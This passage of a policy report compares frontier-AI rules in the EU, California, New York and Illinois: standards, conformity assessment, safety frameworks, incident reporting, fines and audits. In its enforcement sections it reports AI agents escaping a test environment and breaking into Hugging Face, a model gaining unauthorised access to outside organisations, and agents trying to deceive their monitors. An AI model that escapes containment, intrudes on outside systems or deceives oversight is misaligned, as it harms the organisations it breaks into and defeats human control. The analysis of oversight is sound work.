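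Small firms can avoid most of this work through the lighter registration if they build on a model that another company has already taken through the full process. Many seem to be doing so. In September and October 2026, 224 apps and functions were registered this way, compared with 68 in May and June.

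## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems according to what people use them for, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. It has no general launch test like the one almost every public chatbot in China goes through. Companies based outside the EU must also comply if they put their systems or models on the European market.

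The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses, such as hiring, if the system meets detailed requirements. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

### From the law to a technical standard

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a safety component in a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. Or it may serve a purpose on a list that covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, the courts, and elections.

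The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and give customers clear instructions. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to oversee it. The maker must also have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for meeting these requirements reliably.

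These requirements are broad. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a hiring tool, for example, and doesn't specify how to measure its bias. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission requested them from European standards organisations in May 2023. Most of the work fell to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

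The committee's drafts go out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and the national bodies normally vote on the final text. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard gives a "presumption of conformity" only after that citation, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. They can still act if they find evidence that it doesn't.

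Using a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use one has to show by other means that it complies. If the standards organisations don't deliver adequate standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same legal effect.

### A hiring tool and a face-recognition system

The Act exempts some systems that only do minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs is not exempt, because scoring individual applicants is profiling. Unlike in New York, the weight an employer gives the score makes no difference.

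The company would use a procedure called internal control:

1. It sets up its quality management system and writes the technical documentation, including the results of its tests.
2. It checks its own procedures and documentation against the Act's requirements.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the software in an EU database.
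4. After the sale, it monitors how the software performs and reports serious incidents to a national authority.

Nobody outside the company that develops hiring software has to examine it before it goes on sale. Employers who use the software must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that they use it. If a national authority has doubts about the software, it can demand the documentation, test the software and order it off the market.

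Now suppose that another company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned supporters. Biometric systems are the only ones on the list of high-risk purposes that may need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. (Software that merely confirms a person's claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock, is not on the list.)

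According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, this company can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. If such standards don't exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation, may obtain the training data and run its own tests, and then grants or refuses a certificate.

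| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses except biometrics | The maker |
| Biometrics, with standards fully applied | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

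A national market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

One odd result is that finishing the standards will probably reduce outside checks on biometric systems, since it will let companies assess themselves.

### Is self-assessment enough?

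For most listed uses, the company that builds a system also judges whether it complies, and it profits from finding that it does. The EU requires far more of the company than New York does, but it doesn't require an outsider to confirm compliance before the sale. New York requires an outsider to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratios.

The Act's preamble justifies limiting the role of professional certifiers at first on the grounds that they had little experience with the kinds of risk AI poses. Outside assessment also has weaknesses. Companies choose and pay their notified bodies, and some bodies that certified medical devices failed badly.

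The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, including hiring, without a new law. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But it will have trouble judging internal control if national authorities rarely inspect anything, as happened in New York. The early signs are poor. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

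### The delay and the Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk AI were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products, but the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products.

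Many systems will have longer to comply. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it rewards them for launching before the deadline and leaving the design unchanged.

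The Omnibus changed the Act's duties as well as its dates. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend to include equivalent requirements. Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The Act became stricter in one respect, because since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, if that is their purpose or if they lack reasonable safeguards.

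The standards may still arrive late. The first major one, EN 18286, covers only quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption in July 2026 and lists it as in force since October. Companies get the presumption of conformity only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal. In June, the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still marked the standard as "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act.

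The standard on risk management is further behind. A draft went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standard among 35 documents the committee is still developing. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. On that estimate, companies needed the full set by the start of December 2026 to meet the new deadline. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has an interest in both the demand for testing and the burden on industry. The paper also warns that the yearly cost of following the standards could keep start-ups out of the market.

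### Who writes the standards

Because the Act's requirements are general, the people who draft the standards make many of the important decisions. For a hiring tool, they could influence which biases a company has to look for and how much bias is too much. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Euronews that delegating public policy to a private body was "deeply problematic".

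The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, doubts that technical standards can resolve the political questions that lawmakers left open. Standards committees know how to specify a test procedure, but they have no special authority to decide how much discrimination or intrusion society should accept.

Industry also has by far the largest presence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 55 percent represented companies or consultancies. Another 23 were academics (16 percent) and 13 represented civil society (9 percent). The figures may be inexact, because the committee publishes no list of participants. A head count also doesn't measure influence, and industry engineers have knowledge that a standards committee needs. But members give their time over several years, which a large company can spare far more easily than a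 charity. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted described the barriers to civil society participation as prohibitive, including the time required and the complexity of the process.

CEN and CENELEC maintain that the process is open. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that all national members and stakeholders can take part in the enquiry, "ensuring full transparency and inclusiveness". The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) confirms that people in member countries can comment without belonging to their national standards body. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the missing minutes and the confidentiality rules, the Commission replied that transparency is part of a mandatory code of conduct, and that the committee reminds participants of the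 code at the start of each meeting (European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)).

These replies don't answer the complaint about who drafts the text. Commenting on a finished draft gives much less influence than writing it, and CEN and CENELEC have reduced even that influence. To save time, they decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on some AI standards if the enquiry goes well. When they skip it, they will address the comments only in the next version of the standard, so a trade union could point out a serious flaw and they could still publish the standard with it. They don't skip every vote. For example, CEN records a formal vote on the quality management standard.

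The Commission has the final say over standards because it can refuse to cite a bad one, but refusing becomes harder when standards are late and companies are impatient. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, propose that the Commission take charge of politically contested standards by writing common specifications itself, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. That would make an accountable public body responsible for the political choices, although the Commission would still need technical help, much of it from the same companies.

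### Duties for the most powerful models

The second part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

The most powerful models count as having "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure common in US laws. Developers of these models must also:

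- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much evaluation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more guidance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

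A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and follow it. It must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. It decides in advance how much of each risk it would accept, and it may not release the model if any risk exceeds that level. It normally has to send the AI Office a report by the time of release, with its evaluations and its reasons for accepting the risk. The AI Office does not have to approve the report.

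Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that a model caused it, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

The Code also requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model before release, in addition to the company's own tests. The company can skip this outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, the company must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who test it responsibly.

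Outsiders have a stronger role here than they do under internal control for hiring software. But the company appoints the evaluators and decides what to do about their findings. It also decides whether it qualifies for an exception, at least until the AI Office objects.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Refusing has limited benefits, because the Act still applies and the company must show compliance in another way. According to the Omnibus, developers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but doing so does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

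### The AI Office and its advisers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require companies to correct problems. The Commission can also fine a developer and restrict or withdraw its model. But a company doesn't need permission to release a model.

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the usual budget negotiations.

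Two other bodies advise it. The Commission appoints the scientific panel of independent experts, who must not have ties to AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The panel can't give a company orders, and the Commission may decide not to act on an alert.

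The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It coordinates national authorities, and the Commission must consult it before evaluating a model. However, it can't fine companies or veto the Commission's decisions. The Board will soon have an elected chair with a two-year term, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those within the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, whereas a national authority would supervise a start-up's hiring tool based on the same model. When supervising these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff.

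### Fines

The maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Small companies face the lower of the two.

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |
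| Duties of general-purpose model developers | €15 million or 3% |

A model developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected fine would be €60 million, which would outweigh any smaller gain from breaking the rules. California's maximum fine of $1 million would outweigh only a far smaller gain. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, for the systems it supervises, until the company cooperates.

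### The first enforcement test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

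The AI Act's hardest cases so far come from two incidents in the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

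*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk).

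On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced a fine against any model developer.

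Several civil society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders in an open letter to use every available power if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers have argued that this covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The outcome may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale in the EU. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a dangerous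 model after its release but has little power over a more capable one that escapes during testing before release.

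## Company-written safety rules enforced by California and New York

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them. California requires large frontier developers to do something similar, and New York will too starting January 1, 2027. Both laws let the state fine a company for breaking its own rules, but neither lets officials reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak.

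### SB 1047 and the Board of Frontier Models

California's first attempt was much stricter. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful company would have done. A developer could therefore have fully followed its own procedures and still broken the law.

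SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

The bill would have created a nine-member oversight board, the Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to state Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two.

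The board's main power would have been to approve a state agency's regulations before they took effect. The agency was to update the definition of a covered model every year and set requirements for audits. The board would not have licensed models or inspected companies. The governor would have appointed five members, a majority, which would have limited the board's independence from the governor.

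Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, yet applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems.

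These objections can't fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. Like the earlier bill, it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. It differs mainly in requiring less of those companies.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on their recommendations. The California Assembly analysis describes SB 53's approach as "very light-touch". The law has no oversight board and no duty of reasonable care, and legislators dropped a plan to require audits from 2030. AI companies still disagreed about it. Anthropic was an early supporter but would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

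AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The law requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum standard for any. For example, the company must explain its approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to use any.

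A company must comply with the framework it publishes. It must also review the framework every year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law bans misleading statements about these risks and about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

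SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not. The framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have fewer duties. They must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident would not risk a fine under it.

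### What counts as an incident

Incident reports could give a state early warning of a disaster, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
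- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

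If spies stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody had yet been harmed, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. By the time the developer had to report it, the state would have lost its best chance to help. Only the fourth kind of incident, which involves a deceptive model, clearly covers a near miss, and a company may find it easy to argue that the model didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe by much.

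The public will see little of what companies report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027.

### New York's version

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text almost entirely with California's wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

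Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In March 2026 she signed the amendments she had negotiated with legislators. The table compares the amended act, as set out in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, with California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
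|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
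| Whistleblower rules | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel | None in the act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York's shorter deadline may matter less than what triggers it. In California, a company has 15 days from discovering an incident, so it could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough. But New York also adopted California's four kinds of incident, so the theft of a model may never trigger the deadline.

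The two laws require nearly identical frameworks, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. California requires companies to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. Legislators bargained for these words, which could help New York's Attorney General challenge a framework that contains only good intentions.

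California protects whistleblowers more clearly than New York does. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees, such as an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else, have to rely on general whistleblower law, as all employees do in New York.

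New York's law sets up stronger administration than California's. Large frontier developers must register with a new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), update their registration at least every two years and share the office's running costs. DIGIT can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, after a hearing. It can also make regulations and add reporting requirements without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers.

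DIGIT is still very small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The act provides little basis for such a requirement, because it mentions extra requirements only for reporting and publishing information. A rule about how to build a model would probably need new legislation. The Attorney General, Letitia James, announced her own AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

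### What New York cut

The RAISE Act lost its strictest provisions in two stages. The version Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. Fines could reach 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15 percent for a repeat violation. A company that had spent $2 billion would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation.

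In June, the legislature passed an amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) without the audits and whistleblower protections, and with fixed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million instead of the percentages. The bill still banned developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could seek a court order to enforce the ban. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

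The negotiations with Hochul removed the ban, the court orders and the record-keeping duty, and cut the fines by at least 90 percent. They also greatly narrowed the definition of a safety incident. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls or a model acting on its own initiative, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

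The law's coverage also changed. The June bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whereas the final act uses a revenue threshold. Route Fifty points out that some well-funded AI developers have little or no revenue, and that Chinese developers tend to have less than American ones. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and built one of the world's most capable models could be exempt from most of the act until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

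Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Gounardes, still considered the outcome a success because it went beyond California's law. He said it proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". The final act does go further on the reporting deadline and the new office, but it drops the June bill's ban on some releases.

### Eight minutes of revenue

The fines are small for the companies that can face them. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and $3 million, New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation, about every 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be about $2 billion for a company that sustained that rate for a year.

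Both states set the maximum fine per violation, so fines can add up, but 20 violations of SB 53 would cost Anthropic less than three hours of revenue. If delaying a release by a week to finish a safety test would cost a company far more than $1 million in sales, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. The laws depend heavily on companies' concern for their reputations and willingness to obey the law for its own sake.

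### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. He brought the suit under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Xinhua's account of the complaint doesn't mention a claim under SB 53.

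The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety and security (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases.

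A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangers the public and critical infrastructure by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The California Attorney General's Office adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

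OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It says that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

In this suit, Bonta is using these older laws to ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. SB 53 lets him seek only fines for safety violations. The fines he is seeking in this suit are much smaller than those under SB 53, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court found 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled.

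It would also be hard to treat the July attack as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. That leaves the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. Bonta accuses OpenAI's models of trying to deceive the systems that monitor them. But he would have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that the behaviour occurred during a test designed to provoke it. Bonta could answer that the test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to see whether the agents would escape.

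The state could still use SB 53 in the case. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which allows the state to rely on violations of other statutes, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also states that its duties do not replace those under other laws, so OpenAI can't defend itself just by showing that it complied with it.

### Can a company comply by promising little?

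The main objection to both laws is that they reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until two outside teams have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards, while another promises only to "consider appropriate testing". If the first developer releases such a model after only one outside test, it has broken its framework and could face a fine. The second could release a similar model with no outside testing and have a good argument that it kept its promise. The first developer therefore has a reason to make its framework vaguer.

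Defenders of the laws reply that they make public promises enforceable and let outsiders compare them, for example to see whether a company has promised less than its rivals on biological weapons. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but the information was not consistent or complete enough. A company could previously ignore its framework without breaking any law specifically about AI safety. Now it must cover the same topics as its competitors, follow what it wrote and explain any important change.

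An allegation against OpenAI supports both sides. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

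OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous.

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific violation only because OpenAI had published a framework. But the framework's ambiguity helped OpenAI, which had written it, and the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide who was right because only the Attorney General can sue for these violations.

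A company can also weaken a promise that has become inconvenient, because the promise is binding only until the company changes its framework. Both laws let it make the change without official approval and publish the new version and its reasons up to 30 days later. Comparisons between companies are also limited, because companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and each chooses its own way of measuring danger.

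Even so, published promises can be useful outside these two laws. Bonta's deception claims depend on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what he says it did. A prosecutor can prove such a difference more easily when a company describes its precautions precisely, which gives companies another reason to be vague.

New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a July bill meant to address this problem, would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether its public statements and redactions were justified. It would also identify where the framework needed more clarity or detail. At first the company could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other and the fee didn't depend on the findings. From 2029 it would have to choose one accredited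 by DIGIT.

The verifier would have access to unredacted documents and would publish a summary of its report. The summary could embarrass a company with a vague framework, but the bill would not require the company to rewrite the framework.

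## Yearly outside audits in Illinois

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement much like the one in that New York bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws by making large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good.

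### Who must comply, and when

Like the other two laws, the act covers large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It also combines New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents with whistleblower protections similar to California's.

The general duties start on January 1, 2027. From then on, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it has filed a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and published reports on new models start the same day. The duties to follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90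 days before the audit duty applies.

A company must publish the results of an audit within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The public may therefore not see the first results until late 2028 or even 2029.

### How the audit works

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois doesn't license auditors or approve the company's choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could apparently qualify by bringing in outside specialists.

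The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer that also buys its consulting services. The act also doesn't expressly exclude an auditor who helped write the framework, whereas New York City's hiring law excludes anyone who helped build the tool being audited. The audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest, but there is no limit on how long a firm can keep auditing the same developer.

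The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets or public safety, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to the model. It also doesn't specify what the auditor should conclude if the company withholds something.

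The auditor then has to say whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. That section also requires reports on new models and summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must describe any material deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. Other sections cover incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident.

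The company publishes a summary of the findings and a copy of the report on its website. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must normally describe and justify each redaction, and keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

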